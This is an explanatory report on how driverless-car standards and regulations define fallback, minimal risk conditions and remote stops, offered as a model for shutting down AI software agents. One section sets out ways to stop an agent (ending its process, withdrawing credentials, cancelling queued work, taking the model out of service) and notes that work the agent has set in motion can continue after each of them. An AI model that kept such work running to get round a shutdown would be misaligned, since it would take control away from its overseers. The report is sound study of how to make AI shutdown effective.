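# Minimal risk conditions and remote stops in autonomous vehicle regulation as a model for AI shutdown

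## Terms and kinds of stop: driverless cars and software agents

Standards bodies and regulators have written rules about where a driverless car may end up when it can no longer drive properly, and about who may order it to stop. They call an acceptable result a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. AI systems that work on computers raise a similar problem because they may also be in the middle of a task when somebody wants them to stop. The rules for cars are a worked-out solution to compare with.

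If a driverless car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in the middle lane of a motorway and one of its forward sensors fails, the computer has to keep driving, with worse information than before, until the car has stopped somewhere tolerable. Cutting the power, the natural response with most faulty machines, would switch off the computer that steers. The car would then roll on with nobody in control, covering most of 90 metres in the next three seconds.

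Where that is depends on the vehicle and the road. An entry in an EU-funded glossary, FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow shuttle in a town, with damage to its forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), might stop immediately. A sudden stop would be dangerous on the highway, but the shuttle is moving slowly enough that stopping endangers few people, and it would be risky to keep driving when it can't properly sense what is ahead.

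### The vocabulary of automated driving

Most of the terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, from SAE International, an association of engineers. The taxonomy is voluntary, but regulators borrow from it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, defines an automated driving system partly by SAE's levels in its draft *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). J3016's international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision, so some of the wording may change.

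An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire *dynamic driving task* on a sustained basis. This task covers steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road and responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes choosing the destination and deciding when to set off, so a robotaxi that goes where a dispatcher sends it still performs the whole task. Automatic emergency braking on an ordinary car does not count as driving automation, because it acts only for a moment.

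Most such systems are designed to work only in certain conditions, such as particular types of road, weather, speeds and hours. These conditions are called the *operational design domain* (ODD). One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A brief departure from these conditions may not require a response. A system that needs visible lane markings may continue through a short stretch of faded paint by following the car in front or a digital map, and react only if the markings stay missing. SAE International leaves it to the ADS to determine when such a change calls for a response, so the decision to stop usually starts with the system itself.

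*Fallback* is the response when the ADS fails or leaves its operational design domain. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025) briefly defines it as either a person taking over the driving or the ADS bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. A system may drive well for hours but be unable to end the trip reliably without help.

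### Levels 3 and 4

That is the difference between level 3 and level 4. SAE's levels run from 0 to 5, and a human driver supervises throughout at levels up to 2, so the term ADS applies only from level 3 upward. At level 3 a person must carry out fallback. This *fallback-ready user* need not watch the road but must be qualified to drive and able to respond to a request from the system or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. If a radar sensor fails, for example, the ADS issues a request and keeps driving, more slowly, for several seconds while the person takes over. The person then decides whether to drive on or stop the car.

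At level 4 the ADS must be able to perform the fallback without human help. Anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. When a level 4 motorway system nears the end of the motorway, it can alert that passenger to take the wheel, but if the passenger doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. Level 5 works the same way but isn't limited to an operational design domain.

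A system's level records what its manufacturer designed it to do, not how competent it is. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. Some level 3 systems can pull over by themselves, but only when there is a clear shoulder beside them. Such a system stays at level 3 however often it succeeds, because level 4 requires it to succeed whenever the need arises within its domain. The user's role is likewise set by the design, so a level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still formally the fallback-ready user.

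The levels also differ in how fast a person can switch the system off. At level 3 the ADS has to disengage immediately when the user asks. At levels 4 and 5, designers may deliberately build in a delay. SAE International gives the examples of a car partway round a tight curve and a car in a fast convoy with small gaps. In the second case, the ADS would leave the convoy before disengaging, because a human driver might not be able to hold the gap safely.

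### How the car comes to a stop

The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that takes a car from normal operation to its minimal risk condition. *Intelligent transport systems* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2024) sets out minimum requirements for it. The manoeuvre aims for the safest stop the car can achieve, which ISO distinguishes from the quickest. The car slows and steers as the situation allows rather than just braking hard, and it may break a traffic rule, for instance by stopping in its lane, if that lowers the risk. What counts as minimal is disputed, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has called the term ambiguous.

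ISO treats the manoeuvre as a last resort. A car that pauses within its operational design domain and then carries on has not performed one, and once a car has begun one, the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically. The standard covers the manoeuvre from start to end, but not how the system should detect a failure and decide to begin. ISO left that out because a great many situations can trigger a manoeuvre and the industry has no agreed way to classify them.

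All of this assumes that the ADS still works. If both the main and the backup power are lost, or the computer fails completely, the car may have a *failure mitigation strategy*, a vehicle function separate from the ADS that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. The same function can be used when a level 3 user never responds to the request to take over. The result may look the same as a minimal risk condition, which can also be a stop in lane. But an ADS in fallback can choose between stopping on the shoulder and stopping in the lane, whereas a failure mitigation strategy only stops the car in its path. Cutting the power therefore need not leave the car moving out of control, provided someone has already built this separate function into it.

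People can intervene remotely in two ways. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the vehicle advice or a new goal while the ADS keeps driving. For example, if a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, a remote assistant can look through the car's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. In *remote driving*, the remote person does some or all of the steering and braking in real time, for example to bring a broken-down delivery vehicle back to its yard. The bag example is assistance even though a human made the key decision, because the definition depends on who performs the driving task.

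### Four kinds of stop

Much of the confusion about stalled robotaxis comes from running together stops that different people, or no people, set in motion.

The vehicle's own fallback starts without anyone requesting it, when the ADS detects a failure or the edge of its domain. Not every stop that the vehicle initiates is fallback in the strict sense, however. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped in the road because the traffic signals had gone out. According to a background paper for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the cars eventually completed their trips. Under ISO's definition, at least some of those stops may have been long pauses rather than fallback.

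A remote command comes from the company that operates the car. Under the California DMV's draft rules, a remote assistant may prompt the ADS to reach a minimal risk condition without becoming a remote driver. The ADS still has to work out how to get there, so the command requires a connection and an ADS working well enough to carry it out, and a car in trouble may lack either.

People at the scene may also want to stop or move a driverless car. SAE International envisages that a passenger in a vehicle without driver controls might pull an emergency stop lever. The ADS would respond by reaching a minimal risk condition, if there is a shoulder to use, or by stopping in its path. In 2023, activists disabled driverless cars from outside by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Firefighters and police often want a stationary car out of their way, and a 2024 California law, AB 1777, provides for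 emergency officials to move a vehicle or have it moved.

A regulator's order applies to the whole fleet through the company's permit. Until 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke that permit. Its new powers, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, also let it limit a fleet's size and the places, speeds and weather in which the fleet may drive. Such an order does not itself stop a moving car, so any cars on the road when it arrives still have to return to base or park.

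Some orders fall between these kinds. Under AB 1777, emergency officials can send a company an *emergency geofencing message*, an order to keep its vehicles out of an area or have them leave it. The officials may be at the scene, but the company directs the cars.

Any stop can lead to what the DMV calls *immobilization*: a driverless vehicle has stopped in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs a person to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. The California State Assembly also uses "immobilize" for what a remote operator does to a car deliberately, but this report uses the word in the DMV's sense.

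### What shutting down a software agent can mean

A *software agent* is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as code, web browsers, accounts and payments. Suppose a shop has set one to move its customer records from an old database to a new one and to refund customers whom the old system overcharged. Halfway through, the owner notices that some of the refunds are far too large and wants the agent shut down. *Shutdown* in the broad sense means making an AI system stop acting, and the owner could do this in several different ways.

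- Ending the process stops the program that runs the agent, at whatever step it has reached. Half the records may be in one database and half in the other. Refunds that the bank has already accepted still go through, and a separate program that the agent started earlier may keep running.
- Withdrawing credentials means cancelling the passwords, keys and payment permissions that the agent uses. The process can carry on, but it can no longer open the database or send money once the cancellation takes effect (some services honour an open session until it expires). Nor can it tidy up the records it left half moved.
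- Cancelling queued work deals with what the agent has already arranged for later, such as a batch of refunds due at midnight or emails waiting to go out. These don't need a running agent. Unless someone finds and cancels them, they happen anyway.
- Taking a model out of service happens further away. The company that provides the underlying AI model stops answering requests to it, and every agent that depends on the model loses it at the next step, including agents that were doing their work properly. The midnight refunds go out all the same.

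Taking one of these measures does not trigger the others. The shop's owner might need more than one, and the order can matter. For instance, an owner who ends the process before checking the queue may lose the quickest way to find out what is in it.

The owner wants the system to end up in a *safe state*, a condition in which it can be left without continuing to cause harm. For the shop, that might mean that no payments are pending and all the records are in one place, or at least that there is a reliable note of where each one is. A *compensating action* is a step that undoes or offsets an earlier step that can't simply be cancelled. For example, if an excessive refund has reached a customer's account, the shop has to ask for the money back.

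Engineers specify a driverless car's stop by the state in which it ends, and they allow the car some time and driving to reach that state. People who discuss shutting down an AI system usually describe a switch, which is a way to start a stop, and lawmakers in the European Union and California have drafted requirements to provide one. Specifying a stop by its end state can work for software only if someone can say what state an agent like the shop's should end in and who may put it in that state.

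## The SAE definition of a minimal risk condition

SAE International's J3016 defines a minimal risk condition (MRC) as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated driving system (ADS) may bring the vehicle at the end of fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". A car driving home at 20 km/h after a fault has therefore not reached an MRC. A car that could physically continue but shouldn't, for example because the fog is thicker than its designers allowed for, still needs to reach one.

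Despite the word "minimal", the definition only requires a reduction in risk, and SAE International doesn't say how large (recent UN rules use *mitigated risk condition* instead). Almost any controlled stop is less dangerous than continuing at full speed with broken sensors, so the definition alone rules out very little. Most of the argument about the definition concerns a car that has stopped in a live traffic lane.

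The wording dates from April 2021. SAE International and ISO began work on a successor in August 2023 but have not published it, and researchers still rely on the 2021 text. For example, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes it in full. The 2018 edition did not require the condition to be stable or stopped. SAE International's announcement of the 2021 changes, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), lists first a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4, which the definition of an MRC risks blurring.

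### An end state that varies

At levels 4 and 5, the form of the minimal risk condition depends on the type and extent of the failure, the operational design domain and the conditions at the time. The car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lane before stopping, or drive back to its depot.

SAE International gives several examples. A motorway car with a serious fault moves out of the traffic lanes before it stops. A driverless city vehicle switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. If the main power supply fails, the ADS uses a backup to reach its stop. The surroundings can also affect where a vehicle stops. On a bridge without a shoulder, the same city vehicle with the same fault would have to choose between stopping in its lane and driving on to the far side. An ADS in fallback may limit its speed and steering and temporarily leave its operational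 design domain.

At level 3, fallback might not end in an MRC. For example, if a traffic-jam system reaches a crash scene and prompts the user to take over, the user may steer around the wreck and keep driving.

A definition probably needs this flexibility, since a vehicle can't follow a rule such as "always reach the shoulder" on a road without one. But the failures the definition allows for include failures of the ADS itself, so a system that has little ability left, or never had much, has an easier target to meet.

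### Attainable and expected conditions

Writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society in 2022, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that this makes the definition of level 4 circular. A system is level 4 if it can reliably reach an MRC without human help. If the MRC is whatever state a given ADS can still reach in its current circumstances, then every ADS that manages to stop the car has reached its MRC. Even a system that can only stop in its own lane would qualify as level 4, which would leave nothing at level 3. Yet such a system is close to the textbook example of level 3, a feature that asks the driver to take over and, if nobody responds, stops the car without reliably getting it to the shoulder.

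J3016 contains a partial answer. If a level 3 user never responds, the stop that follows can count as a failure mitigation strategy, which is a function of the vehicle and not of the ADS, so the ADS has not reached an MRC. This keeps level 3 distinct from level 4, but the level then depends on which component applied the brakes, so two cars could stop in the same lane for the same reason, one at level 3 and the other at level 4.

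The document is also inconsistent. Its level 3 systems that need a clear shoulder to reach an MRC make sense only if stopping in the lane doesn't count, whereas the notes on the MRC itself allow a stop in the current path. Smith likewise finds the term in two senses, and proposes a name for each:

- The *attainable* MRC is the state that the car can reach given the limits of the ADS, of the rest of the vehicle and of the surroundings.
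- The *expected* MRC is the state that the car should reach given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and of the surroundings, ignoring those of the ADS.

Smith applies the distinction to three level 4 cars, all of which end up stopped in a traffic lane with their hazard lights on, calling for help.

If a car's driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder. Even a flawless ADS could do no better than stop in the lane, so that stop is both the attainable and the expected MRC. The two are also the same when a blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road for everyone, including human drivers.

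The remaining car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It can no longer detect whether the path to the shoulder is clear, so stopping where it is may well be the best it can do, and that is its attainable MRC. But its wheels, steering and brakes still work and the shoulder is still available, so the expected MRC is a stop on the shoulder, which the ADS has failed to reach.

Safety engineers always assume that parts will sometimes fail, so Smith doesn't treat such a failure as proof of bad engineering or of a false claim to level 4. Nor should the car attempt a blind lane change to meet the expectation. A human driver blinded in the same collision might also stop in the lane, but unlike a human, a car can be redesigned by its manufacturer to have spare sensors.

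The expected MRC thus sets a minimum standard, which is that the car stops outside the active traffic lanes unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. The standard is the same at every level, but the human has to meet it at level 3 and the ADS at level 4. A poor design no longer lowers the standard. A car without adequate backup power faces the same expectation as a car that has it, and will fall short more often.

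The argument against the literal reading of J3016 has no obvious gap, but the remedy depends on somebody saying where the ADS ends.

Smith admits that this line is "tricky both in theory and in practice". Whether a brake actuator belongs to the ADS may depend on whether an ordinary car has the same part, or on whether engineers designed the whole vehicle around automation. SAE International concedes that an ADS may share processors and code with other vehicle systems. If the camera smashed by the deer also served the car's emergency braking, it could be counted as part of the vehicle rather than the ADS. The expected MRC would then be only a stop in the lane, so a manufacturer would have good reason to count it that way.

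Smith replies that J3016 already needs this distinction to separate fallback from failure mitigation, and that it helps to think of the ADS as the counterpart of a human driver. The comparison suggests a rough test of whether a competent person driving the same damaged car could have reached the shoulder. A person could not have done so with a broken driveshaft, but could have after the deer strike, regardless of who owns the camera. The test is less useful for a vehicle that has no steering wheel.

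### Ranking the places to stop

Smith had also suggested ranking the possible end states, from stopping in place or in a traffic lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, has only two categories. In "park vehicle", the car can still steer, brake, accelerate and perceive well enough to leave the lane and park. In "stop-in-path", it can only make a controlled stop in its current path. The consortium prefers parking, and most of the paper covers exceptions to that preference.

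Some of these are clearly beyond the control of the ADS, such as a broken axle, a flooded road or a sudden white-out. In stop-and-go traffic, a car on backup power may run out before it can reach the side. The consortium, which is in effect ranking attainable conditions, also accepts a stop in the lane as an MRC when several redundant sensors give conflicting readings. By Smith's standard, such a conflict is a failure of the ADS, and the expected MRC would still be a stop on the shoulder.

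The consortium classifies a stop as failure mitigation if an insect swarm blinds many sensors at once or if the backup power also runs out. It first excludes passenger-triggered stops from the definition of an MRC, but then includes them in its summary of valid MRCs.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition* (2023) includes the motorway car and town shuttle from FAME's glossary. These examples make a single ranking of stopping places look doubtful. Smith ranks an immediate halt last, yet BSI gives it as a suitable MRC for a slow shuttle with a damaged lidar. The shuttle is also much like the car that hit the deer, since the loss of a sensor prevents it from going further. BSI's wording has become less demanding. In January 2020 it described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June the aim was only to reduce the risk.

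Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, consider the ranking of MRCs in terms of the safety case, a manufacturer's argument that its system is safe. A manufacturer can limit that argument to the operational design domain only if the ADS has ways of staying inside it. They argue that the ADS needs a hierarchy of MRCs because systems degrade in many ways.

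Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, report that this hierarchy orders conditions by how restrictive they are. Whether a condition is acceptable depends on how often the car resorts to it, how risky the position is and how easily someone can resolve the stop. A list of places would not distinguish a fleet with ten three-minute lane stops a month from one with two hour-long lane stops, though the first would block traffic for 30 minutes a month and the second for 120.

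ISO's 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres classifies the manoeuvres that lead to a minimal risk condition. It separates traffic-lane stops from road-shoulder stops and sets detailed requirements for the two simplest types. In a *straight stop* (type 1), the car brakes in a straight line, and in an *in-lane stop* (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane. The ADS chooses a type to suit the vehicle's condition and the traffic, and the standard allows it to switch types partway through.

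A manoeuvre can be included in the classification and still be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that the strategy could be unsafe under their assumptions. The simulation did not test an ADS that can monitor traffic and adjust its braking, so it is evidence against braking without responding to traffic more than against type 1 stops in general. According to Kröger and Brettin, the part of the ISO standard that covers shoulder stops, the kind the consortium prefers, is still a draft.

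### What the manufacturer decides

None of these documents specifies how much risk is acceptable in the final state. Brettin and colleagues adopt a definition of a safe state as one that poses no unreasonable risk, and point out that an MRC may not meet it, because even the least dangerous option available can be too risky. Kröger and Brettin give the example of stopping in a motorway lane, which is usually unsafe because the other traffic is moving much faster. Even a hard shoulder may become unsafe as the traffic changes.

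They suggest restricting the operational design domain so that a car drives only where it could also stop acceptably. This could rule out a long tunnel without a shoulder, even if the car can drive through it perfectly well. The decision would move from the emergency to the planning of the service, when there is time to think. J3016 does not require this, and the manufacturer chooses the domain.

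The manufacturer also decides when the car should stop trying to reach the shoulder. A car with a minute of reserve power could spend most of that minute waiting for a gap in the traffic, or it could stop at once while it still has plenty of power. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium asked standards bodies for criteria for this decision, but it did recommend that a car capable of 120 km/h always keep enough power for a controlled stop from that speed and have a way to stay still without power afterwards.

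A buyer or regulator can learn little about these choices from the SAE level. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) note in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that two level 3 systems may differ in their automated functions and safety measures. They also report, based on a workshop with seven experts and a document review, that policymakers often move from the levels to specific features when they write rules.

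Once a car has stopped, ISO requires human involvement before it resumes, and EU rules require confirmation that the cause of the stop has gone. But the EU leaves the procedure for taking over to the manufacturer's operating manual. In the European and US federal rules they reviewed, Kröger and Brettin found no detailed provisions for a car whose fault persists and that somebody has to remove from the road.

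## UN rules on fallback, from Regulation 157 to Regulation 185

United Nations vehicle regulations have more force than J3016, which only defines terms. Under a 1958 treaty, national authorities check each type of vehicle against the regulations before it goes on sale, and countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 157, the first on an automated driving system, sets numerical requirements for several details of fallback, including times and decelerations. Regulation 185, its successor for driverless vehicles, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, relies much more on the manufacturer's argument that the system is safe.

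### The request to the driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems. These drive a car on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists, which in practice means motorways. They are SAE level 3 systems, so a person has to be ready to take over. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty register. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

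When the system can't continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. It must do this as soon as it detects a failure or an unexpected condition it can't operate in, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. The car keeps driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. The car immediately cuts off any film or game on its own screens, and within 4 seconds the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel.

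If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins what the regulation calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. The driver can respond by overriding the system with the controls. Holding the wheel counts as a response only if the system also confirms that the driver is paying attention, for instance from the direction of their gaze.

The car may skip the 10-second wait after a severe failure, such as the loss of its power supply or of an essential control unit. The manufacturer declares in advance which failures count as severe. A single failed sensor normally doesn't, so the driver still gets the full 10 seconds while the car drives on with its remaining sensors.

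The car can take longer to start braking if the driver is asleep. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a separate warning for up to 15 seconds before it issues the transition demand. If a manufacturer used all of these allowances, a car could carry a sleeping driver for 55 seconds before it began to brake, covering about 2 kilometres at a steady 130 km/h.

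### Stopping times and distances

During the manoeuvre the car should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². It may exceed this in a severe failure, or very briefly to jolt the driver into paying attention. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *a* from a speed *v* stops after *v*/*a* seconds and *v*²/2*a* metres. At 4 m/s² this gives:

- from 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), about 4.2 seconds and 35 metres;
- from 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), about 9 seconds and 163 metres.

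The speed has slightly more than doubled, and the stopping distance is nearly five times as long. Since 4 m/s² is an upper limit on deceleration, these are the shortest stops that the regulation normally allows.

The car travels farther while waiting for the driver than while braking. At a steady 130 km/h it covers another 361 metres in those 10 seconds, so it needs at least 19 seconds and 524 metres to stop after the request. From 60 km/h the total distance is about 200 metres. For events that the system knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires the request to come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, even if the driver never reacts.

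The limit on how hard a faulty car may brake protects the people behind it. Braking at 8 m/s² from 130 km/h would halve the stopping distance, but it would leave the following driver only four and a half seconds to notice and stop. When a collision is imminent, the regulation lets the car brake as hard as it can. Any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an *emergency manoeuvre*, after which the system carries on driving.

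Only the driver can cut a minimal risk manoeuvre short. The hazard lights come on when it starts and stay on after the car has stopped, until somebody switches them off. Once the car is stationary, the system switches off, the car may not move away without manual input, and nobody can reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted. All of this applies even if the fault that triggered the manoeuvre clears after two seconds.

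### Where the car may stop

The regulation refers to a *target stop area* instead of defining a minimal risk condition. This area may be an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane or the car's current lane. The car must choose the area with the "greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". These expressly include failures of the system itself, so a car that has lost the sensors it needs for a lane change may stop where it is. In Smith's terms, this is the attainable condition rather than the expected one.

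But the regulation also allows a system to drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. A system that can only stop in its own lane is therefore limited to 60 km/h, a speed at which it needs 35 metres to stop. This prevents manufacturers from selling a system for motorway speeds that lacks the ability to change lanes in a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it doesn't guarantee that the ability will survive a particular fault. The car must not attempt a lane change if a failure prevents it from doing so safely.

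The rules let the car disrupt other drivers more when it changes lanes in fallback. In an ordinary lane change, the car may not force an approaching vehicle to brake at more than 3.0 m/s². In fallback, the limit is 3.7 m/s², and the car only has to aim to stay within it. The gap to the approaching vehicle may also be half a second of travel instead of a full second when the car is moving towards the shoulder or a slower lane. At 90 km/h, that is 12.5 metres instead of 25.

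The car normally waits 3 seconds after the manoeuvre starts before changing lanes, and it uses the indicator instead of the hazard lights during the lane change. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking.

### The 2026 regulations and their legal status

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for these rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 treaty, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 treaty, to which the United States is a party. The two texts contain largely the same safety requirements.

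Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 treaty of the draft. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by 30 January 2027, and it would enter into force on the day of adoption. A country that objects is not bound, and one that agrees may still announce that it won't apply the regulation from the day it enters into force. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected entry into force in about a month, which doesn't fit this procedure.

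The Global Technical Regulation takes effect differently. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a vote of the forum is enough to establish the regulation. Each party is then expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, and a party that decides it can't must explain why in writing. The vote alone therefore does not oblige carmakers to do anything.

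Regulation No. 185 covers far more than lane keeping on motorways. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, including vehicles with nobody on board who could drive. Waiting 10 seconds for a driver to take over would make no sense in many of them. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road.

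The central document is the safety case, in which the manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the ADS can perform the whole driving task without unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible. UN News reports that the ADS must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

This is probably unavoidable for rules with such a wide scope. ISO faced a similar difficulty when it declined to standardise the triggers for a minimal risk manoeuvre. But checking a safety case is harder than timing whether a car waited 10 seconds, because the authority has to judge whether the manufacturer considered the right situations and has good enough evidence.

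The one number kept from Regulation No. 157 is a deceleration of 4 m/s². According to GlobalAutoRegs, a May 2026 amendment to the Global Technical Regulation put it in an annex table alongside fallback.

### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

Both new texts call the end state a *mitigated risk condition*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Documents 2025* (2025) dates the proposal for this term to 18 February 2025, but in May 2026 the drafters were still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex.

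The new word is more accurate, since J3016 requires only some reduction in risk, but the change does not strengthen that requirement.

The performance requirements cover ordinary traffic, critical situations and failures. They specify when a vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. The draft guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises it, calls for the vehicle to be fully stopped with its parking brake on and perhaps its hazard lights flashing. Depending on the situation and what the system can still do, the vehicle might stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder, leave the highway first or drive to the nearest parking space.

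All four places are acceptable in principle, and the guidance doesn't rank them, which leaves the ranking to the safety case. A manufacturer could argue there that its cars stop in a live lane only when nothing better is possible, and an approval authority could reject the argument. Two authorities might also disagree about the same car.

Leaving the operational design domain is one trigger for fallback, and the drafters discussed whether different systems should meet different standards when this happens. The regulation distinguishes features that can hand over to a fallback user from those that cannot. An earlier version of the guidance suggested that the presence of such a user could justify a lower standard for one type. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that SAE International objected. Under SAE's proposed wording, both types would aim to stop in a safe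 location that complies with traffic rules.

Days later, another proposal recommended dropping a related explanation of how the two types would reach the minimal risk condition, because the working group had not fully explored the differences. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the subject was left for the next phase of work. The guidance only explains the obligations in the regulation and can't add new ones.

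### Which failures a manufacturer reports

Because the new system relies heavily on monitoring, its reporting requirements matter a great deal. Among other events, manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. In April 2026 SAE International proposed revising this item. According to an entry titled *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, SAE argued that the text requires no report if the vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or if conflicts with other road users occur on the way. SAE also pointed out that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop.

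Suppose a car with a faulty sensor swerves towards the shoulder, forces a motorcyclist to brake, then abandons the manoeuvre and stops just beyond a blind bend. It has reached the minimal risk condition because it is stationary with its parking brake on, and this item does not require the manufacturer to report the stop. A fleet could do this every week and still record every fallback as successful.

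Other reporting duties would cover some of these cases. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a general duty to report critical and significant occurrences, which would presumably include a collision beyond that bend. There is also a practical argument for the narrow reading, because without a shared definition of an unsafe place, each manufacturer would apply its own, and the company that reported most candidly would appear to have the worst cars.

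That is a better reason to write a definition than to leave the stops out, though. A regulator who wants to know how well fallback works needs to know at least roughly where the cars ended up. California's reports on immobilization start from the car's position in a travel lane, which is much easier to establish than whether a stop was "safe".

### Remote termination and disruption of traffic

The drafters also had trouble with stops ordered remotely. In document ADS-17-18, dated 4 December 2025, SAE International proposed to clarify the provision on *remote termination*. Australia's proposal on the same subject was in its third revision by 22 December.

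Remote termination ordinarily means ending the system's operation from somewhere else. For a moving vehicle, the term could mean that the ADS stops driving immediately, which would leave nobody driving, or that it must first bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition, which would make the command a request for fallback.

According to a later proposal, the draft of Regulation No. 185 referred to "remote" activities 19 times but defined only remote termination. The proposal's sponsor, according to GlobalAutoRegs, wanted the working group to distinguish remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote intervention, and to say which of them the regulation covers. The request was reasonable, because a person who tells a car to go round an obstacle has much more influence over what it does than a person who watches its camera feed, and an authority should know which of these roles a safety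 case relies on.

A separate clause forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. Taken literally, it could cover almost anything a car does, since even joining a motorway can make other drivers adjust their speed. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance to rule out that reading. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that the proposed wording allows a vehicle to use a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though other road users have to adapt.

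These examples describe ordinary driving. They are less helpful for a car that has reached a mitigated risk condition in the only lane of a busy street and stays there for an hour. Stopping may have been reasonable, because the car could go no further, but whether it was reasonable to stay for an hour depends on how quickly the company could send someone, which has little to do with how the ADS drives. The clause might cover that delay, but the examples don't make this clear.

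### The European Union's version

The EU uses Regulation No. 157 for cars whose driver takes over on request. For vehicles that need no driver, it has its own rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). These rules keep the term "minimal risk condition" and define it much as SAE does. They require a minimal risk manoeuvre when the vehicle reaches the boundary of its operational design domain or when a failure prevents the ADS from driving. The ADS must also aim to perform one after an accident, and passengers must be able to request one.

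The braking limit is again 4.0 m/s², with an exception for severe failures. This is harsh for a bus with standing passengers, which EU rules limit to 2.4 m/s² in any horizontal direction during normal driving, unless specific traffic rules apply. The EU rules allow more in an emergency.

The EU is stricter about where the vehicle stops. It must be the "safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure". Regulation No. 157 also lists system failures among the factors to consider, but this EU rule does not. Read literally, it means that a car with a dead sensor and a clear shoulder beside it should reach the shoulder, which is close to Smith's expected condition. But if the brakes or steering are affected, another EU provision requires the vehicle to allow for its remaining performance.

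If the vehicle has stopped in a bad place, the rules also say that an operator, on board or remote, may ask the ADS to drive it to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed it would cover 100 metres in a minute, which is often enough to clear a junction, provided that the ADS can still drive.

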